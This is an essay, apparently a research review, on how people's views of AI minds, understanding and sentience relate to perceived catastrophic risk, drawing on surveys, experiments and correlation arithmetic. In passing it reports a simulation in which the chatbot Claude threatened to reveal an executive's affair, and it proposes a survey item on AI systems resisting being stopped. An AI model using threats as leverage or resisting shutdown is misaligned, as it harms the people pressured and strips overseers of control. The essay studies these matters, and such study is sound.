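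Psychologists often divide mind attribution into agency (planning and acting) and experience (perceptions and feelings). People usually credit AI with more agency than experience, according to the research reviewed in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025). In one study, people rated a social robot's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, but its experience roughly level with a dead person's. In another, people rated ChatGPT higher for agency than for experience, and both ratings rose after they saw its answers to three prompts.

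The distinction matters for risk because a system that tries to gain power needs something like agency, but it isn't obvious that it needs to feel anything. A survey that combines agency and feeling in one score can therefore hide a link between either one and perceived risk.

### How many people see a mind in AI?

*Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) surveyed 300 US adults about ChatGPT. About two thirds allowed at least some possibility that it had conscious experience, and people who used it more often tended to give it higher ratings for consciousness. The two-thirds figure would include people who think ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious but don't rule it out.

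Far fewer people say outright that AI with feelings exists. The Sentience Institute has tracked American opinion since 2021 in its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results from late 2024, when the institute questioned 1,099 adults recruited to match the census. Only 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, while 45% said it did not and 38% were unsure. When asked whether sentient AI was possible at all, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were unsure.

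A quarter of Americans ruled out feelings in any AI, and nearly half ruled them out in the AI of 2024. Many people were unsure. They are not clearly believers or doubters, so a researcher who counts them as doubters could get a different correlation from one who leaves them out.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which covers the 2021 and 2023 AIMS data, reports that in 2021 Americans already attributed more mind to AI than the researchers had predicted, and that this attribution had risen significantly by 2023. Over the same period, the belief that AI may harm people also became more common, and by 2023, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. That is a much stronger claim than the one in the catastrophe item, which was only that a catastrophe was plausible.

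The two trends don't show that people who were more likely to think AI has a mind also saw more danger in it. ChatGPT became famous between the two surveys, and the news coverage could have persuaded some people that AI thinks and frightened others.

### The 2023 supplement

In 2023, the Sentience Institute added a supplement to the AIMS survey with questions about language models and catastrophic risk. It ran from May to July and had 1,099 respondents. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), the institute recruited them to match census figures for age, gender, race, education, income and region. This makes the sample much more representative than those of Michael and colleagues or Field, although it represents the American public rather than AI researchers.

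Respondents rated the extent to which language models had each of 14 capacities, and the institute combined the ratings into an index of mind attribution. It also combined agreement with three statements into an index of AI risk. People who attributed more mind to language models tended to see less existential risk. This negative correlation is the opposite of what would be expected if doubters saw less risk.

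The sign alone doesn't show how strong the link is. In a sample of this size, a correlation of only −0.06 would be statistically significant but would account for less than half a percent of the variation in people's answers about risk. The risk index is also an agreement score, so it can't show whether someone who sees little mind in AI would give a higher probability of extinction.

Another difficulty is that the mind ratings were about language models, while the risk index was about AI in general. A respondent might think chatbots have hardly any mind and still expect some later system to be dangerous.

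### Why the correlation may be negative

The 14 capacities include "seeking power", which most people would find alarming in an AI system, but also "maintaining human-safe goals" and "being friendly with humans". Someone who attributes the last two to a language model has more or less said that it is safe.

Suppose two people rate only these three capacities, each from 0 to 100. The first thinks language models seek power and are hostile, and so gives "seeking power" 90 and the other two 0, for an average of 30. The second thinks they are friendly and safe, and so gives those two capacities 90 and "seeking power" 0, for an average of 60. The second person's mind score is twice the first's, although both believe that language models have definite motives. If the first person is also more worried, as one would expect, a higher score on the index goes with less worry.

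A low score on the index therefore doesn't necessarily mean a deflationary view. One low scorer may think that a language model is only a text predictor with no goals, while another may think that it has bad goals.

Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between trust in AI and perceived risk among the same 1,099 people. They measured trust with four statements, such as "I trust large language models", and perceived risk with four others: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent personally, people in the USA and future generations. The correlation is about as large as the strongest ones in the survey by Michael and colleagues. Bullock and colleagues did not include mind attribution in this analysis.

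Trust could easily create a negative correlation between mind attribution and risk. If the mind index correlated at +0.4 with trust and had no other connection with risk, its correlation with risk would be about −0.17, which is 0.4 times the correlation between trust and risk (−0.43). The +0.4 is invented, but the real figure could be calculated from the supplement's data.

The overall correlation can even be negative when the belief that language models have drives of their own goes with *more* worry. Imagine an index that is the sum of two equally varied scores, one for friendliness and one for power-seeking. Let *r*<sub>F</sub> and *r*<sub>P</sub> be their correlations with risk, and *r*<sub>FP</sub> their correlation with each other. The correlation between the whole index and risk is then

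(*r*<sub>F</sub> + *r*<sub>P</sub>) / √(2 + 2*r*<sub>FP</sub>).

Suppose that rating AI as friendly correlates with perceived risk at −0.3, and rating it as power-seeking correlates at +0.1. If the two ratings correlate with each other at +0.5 because some people rate AI highly on everything, the average of the two standardized scores correlates with perceived risk at −0.2/√3, or about −0.12. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that people who attribute minds to AI worry less, even though people who think that AI seeks power worry slightly more.

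Answers about the 14 capacities seem to measure more than one thing. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, splits the capacities into three groups: cognitive and relational capacities, self-direction, and feeling. Self-direction is closest to what AI safety researchers worry about, and to the agent view in Field's survey. If self-direction correlated positively with risk, and cognitive and relational capacities correlated negatively, the supplement's results would agree with Field's rather than contradict them.

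Nobody appears to have published the correlation between the self-direction part alone and perceived risk. The Sentience Institute offers the AIMS data to any researcher who wants to test a prediction, so this would be easy to check. It would also help to leave friendliness and safe goals out of the index, and to test whether the negative correlation holds among people who trust AI equally.

Familiarity with AI probably explains less of the correlation than trust does. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis compared the 2024 respondents with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their breakdown of the differences implies that people with more exposure to AI tend to credit it with more mind and feel less threatened by it, which would push the correlation below zero. But in the 2023 data, exposure correlated with perceived risk at only −0.11. Even if exposure correlated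 with mind attribution at +0.3, it would contribute only about −0.03 to the correlation between mind attribution and perceived risk.

The negative correlation might also be genuine, because some people may find a mind reassuring. A being that understands what people want could choose to respect it, while a mindless program might do damage because it can't understand what they want. Gary Marcus worries about unreliable AI for a similar reason. The published index can't distinguish this explanation from simple trust.

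The survey is more than three years old. The institute ran another AIMS wave in 2025, again with a supplement (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). If that supplement repeated the 14 ratings and the risk statements, researchers could see whether the correlation has changed as more people have come to use chatbots.

### Experiments on autonomy and feelings

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly choose which participants read about an AI system with a particular mental quality. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with 2,702 US adults. It separates autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. This distinction is close to the one between agency and experience.

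Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze cools the room and Corion turns itself on. It drops its goal of doing calculations and reads about wind and heat instead. In the version without autonomy, it stays off until somebody turns it on. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for a long time, while in the non-sentient version it feels nothing.

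All the participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated how much mind it had, and said whether they thought robots and AIs in general might be harmful, for example to future generations. Pauketat and colleagues averaged the answers to three such questions, none of which mentions extinction, into a score for perceived harm from 1 to 7.

The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so that some participants read about an assistant that was autonomous but felt nothing, and others about one that had feelings but no autonomy. Converting the results to correlations makes them easier to compare with the surveys:

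| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy and perceived harm | Sentience and perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.14 | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | +0.16 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.12 | no clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.05 | no clear effect |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so in only one of three, the second experiment. There, participants who read that Corion had feelings, and nothing about its autonomy, rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than participants who read that it had no feelings. They apparently assumed that an assistant with feelings also makes its own decisions. That assumption may explain why sentience raised perceived harm, since feelings made no clear difference in the third and fourth experiments, which specified whether Corion was autonomous.

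Across all the outcomes combined, however, sentience had a larger effect than autonomy, mainly because it greatly increased how much mind people saw in Corion. People can thus attribute a great deal of mind to an AI system without feeling much more threatened, if the extra mind they see consists of feelings. This is another reason to analyse the three parts of the AIMS index separately.

The descriptions differed greatly but had only small effects on perceived harm. In the first experiment, the average rating of Corion's autonomy was 12 out of 100 in one group and 75 in the other, but perceived harm differed by only about half a point on the 7-point scale. In the fourth and largest experiment, the effect was even smaller and only just statistically significant.

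These results support a weak version of the assumption about doubters, because people who were led to see less autonomy in an AI system saw slightly less harm from AI. An older experiment, which Pauketat and colleagues cite, similarly found that people who read that a robot was autonomous felt more threatened by robots and were more in favour of halting robotics research. In the newer experiments, however, autonomy had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI. Sentience raised that support in one experiment, lowered it in another and made no clear difference in the third.

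An experiment like this shows how people react to a new description, not how their existing beliefs fit together. A person who has doubted for years that machines have goals may also have settled views on whether to trust technology companies, which five minutes with Corion won't change. The positive effect of autonomy and the negative correlation in the AIMS supplement can therefore both be real.

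Pauketat and colleagues recruited their participants on Prolific, whose users differ from other Americans. In the 2024 comparison, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis found that Prolific users attributed less mind to AI than the census-matched sample did (41 compared with 46 out of 100), felt less threatened (4.5 compared with 4.7 out of 7), and were more than twice as likely to have had a conversation with an AI system. These differences matter less in an experiment, where both groups come from the same website, than in a poll that reports what percentage of Americans believe something. But people who already know AI well may react less to a story about it.

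### Is AI with feelings more dangerous?

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked AI researchers and the public directly whether feelings would make AI more dangerous. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults from Prolific. They told respondents that a system has subjective experience if it perceives and feels things, such as pleasure and pain, from its own point of view. About 6% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation described the topic only as related to AI, so they are unlikely to have joined because of an interest in machine consciousness.

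| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI has subjective experience now (median) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Probability that it never will | 10% | 25% |
| Agree that AI with subjective experience is more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 46% | 59% |
| Disagree | 25% | 14% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% | 41% |
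| Agree that developers should implement safeguards now | 68% | 85% |

The first four rows are probabilities and the rest are percentages of respondents. Most people in both groups were sceptical about current systems, but few were sure that AI would never have experiences. Who counts as a doubter therefore depends heavily on whether the question is about today's AI or the AI of 2100. Specialists are even more confident that such experiences are possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in fields such as digital minds research, AI and philosophy, and their median probability that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience was 90%. Many of these experts chose to study the subject, so they may be unusually open to the idea.

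Many respondents in both groups evidently accept one premise of the assumption about doubters, that AI with feelings is more dangerous than AI without. If they are right, someone who thinks AI will never have feelings has one less reason to worry. But the 59% and 46% don't show whether such people do worry less. Respondents were comparing two kinds of AI, and someone who is certain that AI will never feel anything can agree that it would be more dangerous if it did.

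Even people who reason consistently from this premise might differ only slightly in their risk estimates. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if AI comes to have experiences and at 5% if it does not. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that it will, so the overall risk is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5%, or 5.5%. The second thinks the chance is 70%, which gives 8.5%. Their estimates are only three percentage points apart, although they disagree strongly about machine consciousness and both think it would double the risk.

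Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI could reach human-level performance at various tasks without subjective experience. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No more than half of the AI researchers thought so for any of the tasks. A member of the public who denies that AI can have feelings may therefore also expect it to remain less capable, and capability is one of the main reasons AI seems dangerous. Most of the researchers would reject that inference, so doubts about feelings may affect risk estimates more among the public.

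The main paper compares the two groups but doesn't examine whether individuals' forecasts are related to their views on danger. Differences between the groups can't show this, just as differences between women and men couldn't in the survey by Michael and colleagues.

Views on regulation can't replace a measure of perceived risk either. In the 2023 data, Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk correlated at +0.64 with support for bans on advanced AI, so people who want a ban usually see danger. But someone who isn't afraid of sentient AI could also support banning it, to prevent it from suffering. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether respondents who favoured safeguards wanted to protect people, AI systems or both, because the survey statement didn't specify which risks the safeguards were for.

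Field's survey of AI experts, described in the previous section, provides a more direct comparison. Respondents' answers to the statement about AI welfare barely correlated with their other beliefs, including the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. This makes sense if experts separate the question of what people might owe an AI system from the question of whether it might harm them.

Of the professions in Field's sample, the seven safety researchers agreed most with the welfare statement and least with the claim that the risks are overstated. Even if the two beliefs were unrelated within each profession, the differences between professions would produce a correlation of about −0.1. So any weak tendency in Field's data for people who take AI welfare seriously to worry more about catastrophe could come entirely from those seven people.

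## What a correlation between these beliefs can and cannot show

Suppose Michael and colleagues published the missing correlation between the understanding item and the catastrophe item, and it was +0.15. Researchers who doubt that language models could understand language would then be slightly less likely to find a catastrophe plausible. The doubt might make them less worried, but at least four other processes could produce the same correlation.

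### Five explanations for one number

Doubting that language models understand could itself lower a person's estimate of AI risk. A researcher who decides that the models only rearrange words may stop expecting them to outwit anyone. Her estimate should then fall mainly for catastrophes in which AI escapes human control, since a terrorist can misuse a program that understands nothing. If doubters were equally unworried about misuse, this explanation would look weaker. The 2022 answers can't show whether they were, because the catastrophe item covered only catastrophes caused by the decisions of AI systems and the survey had no matching question about deliberate misuse.

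People's views on AI risk could also influence whether they think language models understand. A researcher who finds talk of extinction embarrassing may like the idea that these models only parrot text because it gives her a reason to dismiss the subject. Someone who is frightened of AI may start to see intentions in a chatbot. Researchers can detect whether the view on risk came first only by surveying the same people more than once.

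One experiment provides slight evidence that alarming material affects how people describe AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans three articles about the dangers of AI, including one about a simulation in which the chatbot Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. After reading them, participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation in more human-like terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this increase strong, but its Bayes factor was only 2.67, so the data were 2.67 times as probable if the reading had an effect as if it had none. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat Bayes factors below 3 as inconclusive. Participants also described different pictures before and after the reading, and they may simply have picked up the articles' vocabulary.

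A confounder, a third factor that affects both beliefs, could create a correlation between them without either belief influencing the other. If the confounder is their only connection, the correlation between the beliefs equals the product of the confounder's correlations with each. To produce a correlation of +0.15, a confounder equally correlated with both beliefs would need a correlation of about 0.39 with each.

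Respondents' backgrounds were only weakly related to their opinions in 2022. Living in the United States had the strongest correlation with the understanding item (+0.22), and belonging to an underrepresented minority had the strongest with the catastrophe item (+0.19). No single background detail that Michael and colleagues analysed could therefore contribute more than about 0.04 (0.22 × 0.19) to the correlation between the two items, and gender contributes even less. Profession may matter more in Field's survey, where a handful of safety researchers held unusual views on several statements.

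General optimism about technology is a more plausible confounder, and it could *hide* a link. Optimists may credit language models with more understanding and also expect less harm from them. To remove the influence of optimism, researchers can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how two beliefs are related among equally optimistic people. Let *r*<sub>UC</sub> be the correlation between belief in understanding and belief in catastrophe, and let *r*<sub>UO</sub> and *r*<sub>CO</sub> be their correlations with optimism. The partial correlation is

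(*r*<sub>UC</sub> − *r*<sub>UO</sub>*r*<sub>CO</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>UO</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>CO</sub>²)].

Suppose optimism correlates at +0.4 with belief that language models understand and at −0.4 with belief in catastrophe. If the correlation between those two beliefs is zero overall, it becomes +0.19 after controlling for optimism. Doubters would then be less worried than equally optimistic believers, even though the two groups looked equally worried overall.

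Respondents may also agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to or, as Michael and colleagues add, to push back against what they see as received wisdom. If these motives explained the correlation, it would probably be stronger among people who argue about AI in public. The team could check this roughly by comparing the 18% of respondents who regularly posted about research on Twitter with the 21% who hardly used it or didn't use it for research. But these groups contain only about 59 and 69 people, so their correlations would have to differ by about 0.36 to be statistically significant.

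Camp loyalty can't explain most of the answers. The first eight principal components captured only 41% of the variation between respondents, and it took 34 to reach 80%. If people had answered mainly by camp, a few components should have captured most of the variation. Part of the variation comes from background details such as employer and location, which the analysis also included.

Finally, the answers may be correlated because both items ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose one respondent in ten agrees with everything and the two beliefs are unrelated among the other nine. If overall agreement is still 51% and 36%, φ is about 0.15, which is the whole of the imagined correlation. At most 17% of respondents in 2022 could have been agreeing with everything, because only 17% agreed that existing methods could solve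 practically any important problem in NLP. Survey designers can test for this habit by reversing one statement for a random half of the respondents. If the habit explains the correlation, reversing the statement will change the correlation sharply.

### How noise weakens a correlation

A researcher who weakly agrees on Monday that language models could understand language may weakly disagree on Friday because a different example comes to mind. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from stable differences between them rather than from this kind of noise. If a question has a reliability of 0.6, 60% of the variation comes from stable differences and 40% from noise.

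Noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2).

If both questions have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.25 appears as 0.25 × √(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.15.

Michael and colleagues asked each question only once, so nobody knows how reliable the answers were. The experiments by Pauketat and colleagues give a rough guide. They report Cronbach's α, which estimates the reliability of a set of questions from how closely the answers agree. It was at least 0.93 for three questions about harm from AI, but only 0.71 to 0.75 for three about whether AI systems can have souls or spirits. Those figures imply a reliability of about 0.8 for a single question about harm and 0.45 to 0.5 for one about souls, so 0.6 is a reasonable guess for one question on a contested subject. This may be too high, because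 α is based on answers from a single sitting and doesn't measure whether people would give the same answers a month later.

The missing observed correlation from 2022 can't be stronger than about 0.28 in either direction. But measurement error can hide a stronger relationship. If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, the true correlation could be as strong as about 0.47, positive or negative.

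The formula assumes that the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other. Someone who hurries through the survey and clicks "agree" each time makes the same error in both answers, and shared errors can make a correlation look stronger than it is. Dividing every published correlation by 0.6 would therefore be a mistake.

Asking several questions about each belief cancels out some of the noise. If three questions measure the same belief with a reliability of 0.6 each, their combined reliability is about 0.82. A true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.20 with three questions per belief, instead of 0.15 with one.

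### How many people a survey needs

Chance can hide a weak correlation in a small sample. The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r*, at the usual 5% significance threshold, is roughly

*n* = 3 + [2.8 / artanh(*r*)]².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% threshold) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). Artanh(*r*) equals ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], which is almost the same as *r* when *r* is small, so halving a small correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

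With 327 respondents in 2022, the team had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.15. To have the same chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.10, they would have needed about 780 people. The table shows how noise and sample size combine when both questions have a reliability of 0.6.

| True correlation | Observed correlation, on average | People needed for an 80% chance | Chance of detection with 327 people |
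|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.24 | about 130 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | about 350 | 78% |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | about 970 | 37% |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | about 2,180 | 19% |

A result that wasn't statistically significant in the 2022 survey would therefore be weak evidence that the beliefs are unrelated. The problem is worse in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Only 87 people finished Field's survey, so a correlation would have to be about 0.3 or more to have an 80% chance of being detected.

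### When people with strong views answer more often

A larger sample doesn't help if the people who respond differ from those who don't. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 100 firmly believe that language models could understand language and that catastrophe is plausible, and another 100 firmly reject both ideas. The other 800 have mild opinions, spread evenly across the four possible combinations. The correlation between the two beliefs in the whole field is 0.20.

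Now suppose that 10% of the people with firm opinions answer a survey, but only 5% of the others do. The survey gets 60 responses, 20 of them from people with firm opinions, and the correlation among respondents is 0.33. The overall response rate is 6%, close to the 5% in 2022. People with firm opinions can easily be more likely to answer a survey on a heated subject, so a correlation among volunteers may overstate the correlation in the field.

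If people from only one side respond, the survey may instead hide the link. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people at a Harvard book talk about AI and extinction. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same statement, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. So little disagreement leaves little variation for another belief to correlate with. If the audience were evenly split on whether language models understand, the correlation (φ) could not exceed about 0.27, even if everyone who did not agree with the priority statement also doubted that models understand.

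### Experiments on how people see language models

Researchers can rule out confounders and reverse causation by randomly assigning people to read or watch different descriptions of AI. Several teams ran such experiments between 2024 and 2026, but none of the experiments covered here asked participants to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The closest outcomes they measured were trust, general feelings about AI and worries about losing control of it.

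Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to explain language models as machines, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch no video or one of three videos of up to five minutes. One video explained how a language model produces text by predicting the next word, another presented language models as tools, and the third presented them as companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

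People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The video about prediction did not lower ratings compared with watching no video. This may be partly because ratings for emotions were already low (1.62 on average outside the companion group), but ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and memory had plenty of room to fall (4.47).

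The video about prediction made people feel more positive about language models, with an average rating of 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 among those who watched no video. But it did not make them more skeptical of the models' mental capacities. If a future experiment finds that explaining prediction reduces fear of catastrophe, the reason could be that the technology seems more familiar, so the researchers would also need to measure whether participants believe the models understand.

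In a second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers, so more positive feelings did not mean uncritical trust.

*Train Yourself as an LLM*, a 2026 experiment, explained training more actively, by having 141 participants play the part of a language model being trained. Another 133 were in a control group. The role-players scored higher on knowledge of AI afterwards (55.2 compared with 51.4). Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the role-players and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limitations. There is little sign that learning how training works reduced trust any further.

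Other teams changed only the wording. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of fictional AI products, one described in human-like terms and the other in plainer ones, and asked which they would trust more or expect to give better output. Human-like wording made no difference overall. In the first of two rounds, however, people preferred products described with words for thinking, such as "know" or "decide", and between 54% and 64% chose them as the one they would trust. But trusting a product such as a shopping assistant is very different from judging whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

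Hou and colleagues came closest to measuring that kind of risk. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans without a computer science background three articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The analysis covers 718 people who passed a reading test. Before and after reading, they rated statements about losing control of AI, including one that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems.

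For both technologies combined, the data were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. For language models alone, the ratio was 1.9, which is inconclusive. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the statements after the reading were more extreme than those before it. Among people who read about language models, it fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale with human-like wording and by 0.41 with plain wording.

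Converted to a correlation, this difference is about +0.08, with human-like wording linked to more worry, but the data are compatible with values from about −0.02 to +0.19. The experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, in which an AI assistant's autonomy raised perceived harm, produced correlations between +0.05 and +0.14. The two sets of results are compatible, even though only one team reports an effect.

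The subject of the articles mattered more than the wording. Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell by about 0.35 points among those who read about language models and by about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. The difference between these two drops is three times as large as the difference between human-like and plain wording for language models. People may find it harder to imagine losing control of AI after reading about a program that recommends films.

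The wording also may well not have changed what people believed about language models. When participants described a chatbot conversation in their own words, those who had read the human-like articles used no more human-like language than those who had read the plain ones. If beliefs didn't change, the experiment can't show how changing them would affect risk estimates. This is a more serious limitation than the sample size, because recruiting more people wouldn't fix it.

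People's opinions can change after a short session. Participants who read about the dangers of AI rated its effect on society as less positive, by 0.40 points out of five, and lost confidence in safety testing. At the Harvard event, where the audience did give probabilities of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 29 of the 89 people moved to a higher range afterwards, six moved to a lower one and 54 did not change. But that event had no control group, and the speaker argued that AI in general is dangerous, rather than that language models do or don't understand.

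The moderator did raise one argument linking the two. Because language models learn from human writing, they may be better able to interpret human goals and values, which would make them *safer*. Someone who accepts this argument would see less risk in a model that understands more, so an experiment that strengthened participants' belief that models understand could reduce fear in some and increase it in others.

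Researchers could test reverse causation with the same method by changing people's worry first. A team at the University of Zurich has already shown more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI, some presenting it as a catastrophic risk. If such headlines also made readers more willing to say that language models understand or have goals, that would show that fear can shape these beliefs.

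### A survey that would measure the link

A better survey would ask separately about understanding, capability, goals and feelings, and would keep today's systems apart from future ones. It would also ask for the probability of a defined catastrophe by a fixed date, broken down by cause. These four questions could form its core:

1. **Understanding.** "By understanding, we mean working out what a text implies about the situation it describes, including things it does not state. From 0 to 100, how well do today's best language models understand ordinary English? How well will the best ones in 2036?"
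2. **Capability.** "What percentage of the jobs that people now do entirely at a computer could today's best AI systems do as well as an experienced worker, without help? What percentage could the best systems do in 2036?"
3. **Goals.** "An operator tells an AI system to stop halfway through a task. Nobody has instructed it to keep going. In how many of 100 such cases would one of today's best systems try to avoid stopping? In how many would one of the best systems in 2036?"
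4. **Catastrophe.** "What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, a catastrophe in which AI plays an essential part kills at least 100 million people within a year? Give a separate probability for each main cause: (a) people deliberately use AI to cause it; (b) an AI system that people rely on fails; (c) an AI system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it."

A question about feelings could take the same form as the one about understanding. The first question's definition of understanding leaves out Bender and Koller's requirement that a program recover what the speaker intends, so a separate question should cover that requirement. The catastrophe question avoids the word "decisions", which put off some respondents in 2022. None of the questions is about whether AI is friendly or has safe goals, unlike the mixed index of mind attribution in the AIMS supplement.

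The survey should also record profession, country, gender, use of AI and general optimism about technology. Bullock and colleagues controlled for a similar list in the 2023 AIMS data, including political orientation, education, income and exposure to AI. But researchers should be careful about controlling for *capability*. Doubt about understanding may lower risk estimates by making people expect less capable AI. If so, comparing only people with the same expectations about capability would remove the effect the survey is meant to find.

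The same people should answer the questions again after a year. Also asking a few hundred of them again after two weeks would show how reliable the answers are, since few will have changed their minds by then. Without this check, noise could look like a change of opinion. Someone who gives an unusually high probability the first time will probably give a lower one the next time, whatever they believe about language models.

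Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the answers:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Doubt lowers the risk estimate | Among people who start with the same risk estimate, those who score low on question 1 lower their estimates more over the following year, mainly for cause (c). |
| Low concern encourages doubt | Among people who start with the same score on question 1, those with low answers to question 4 become more doubtful over the year. |
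| A third factor drives both | The link between questions 1 and 4 largely disappears among people with the same profession, country and level of optimism. |
| Respondents signal a camp | The link is strong among people who argue about AI in public, weak among others, and about the same for all three causes. |
| The questions share wording | The link is strong between two agree-or-disagree statements on these subjects but nearly disappears with questions 1 and 4, which ask for numbers of different kinds. |

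Several explanations could be true at once, so the results may support more than one row. The timing in the first two rows also does not prove cause, because an event between the two rounds, such as a serious AI accident, could affect doubters and believers differently.

The survey would need about 780 people to complete both rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.10. If a third dropped out during the year, it would have to start with about 1,170. At the 15% response rate that AI Impacts got in 2023, it would have to invite about 7,800 researchers, fewer than half as many as AI Impacts contacted.

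An experiment within the survey would give stronger evidence of causation. Before answering questions 1 and 4, a random half of the respondents could read about the octopus on the telegraph cable, and the other half about the model that learned Othello. Even if the texts changed belief in understanding, they would probably have only a small effect on risk estimates. If the choice of text correlated at 0.3 with belief in understanding, and that belief affected risk estimates with a correlation of 0.25, the choice of text would correlate with risk estimates at only 0.075. Detecting a correlation that small would take about 1,400 people, nearly twice as many as Hou and colleagues had across all their groups.
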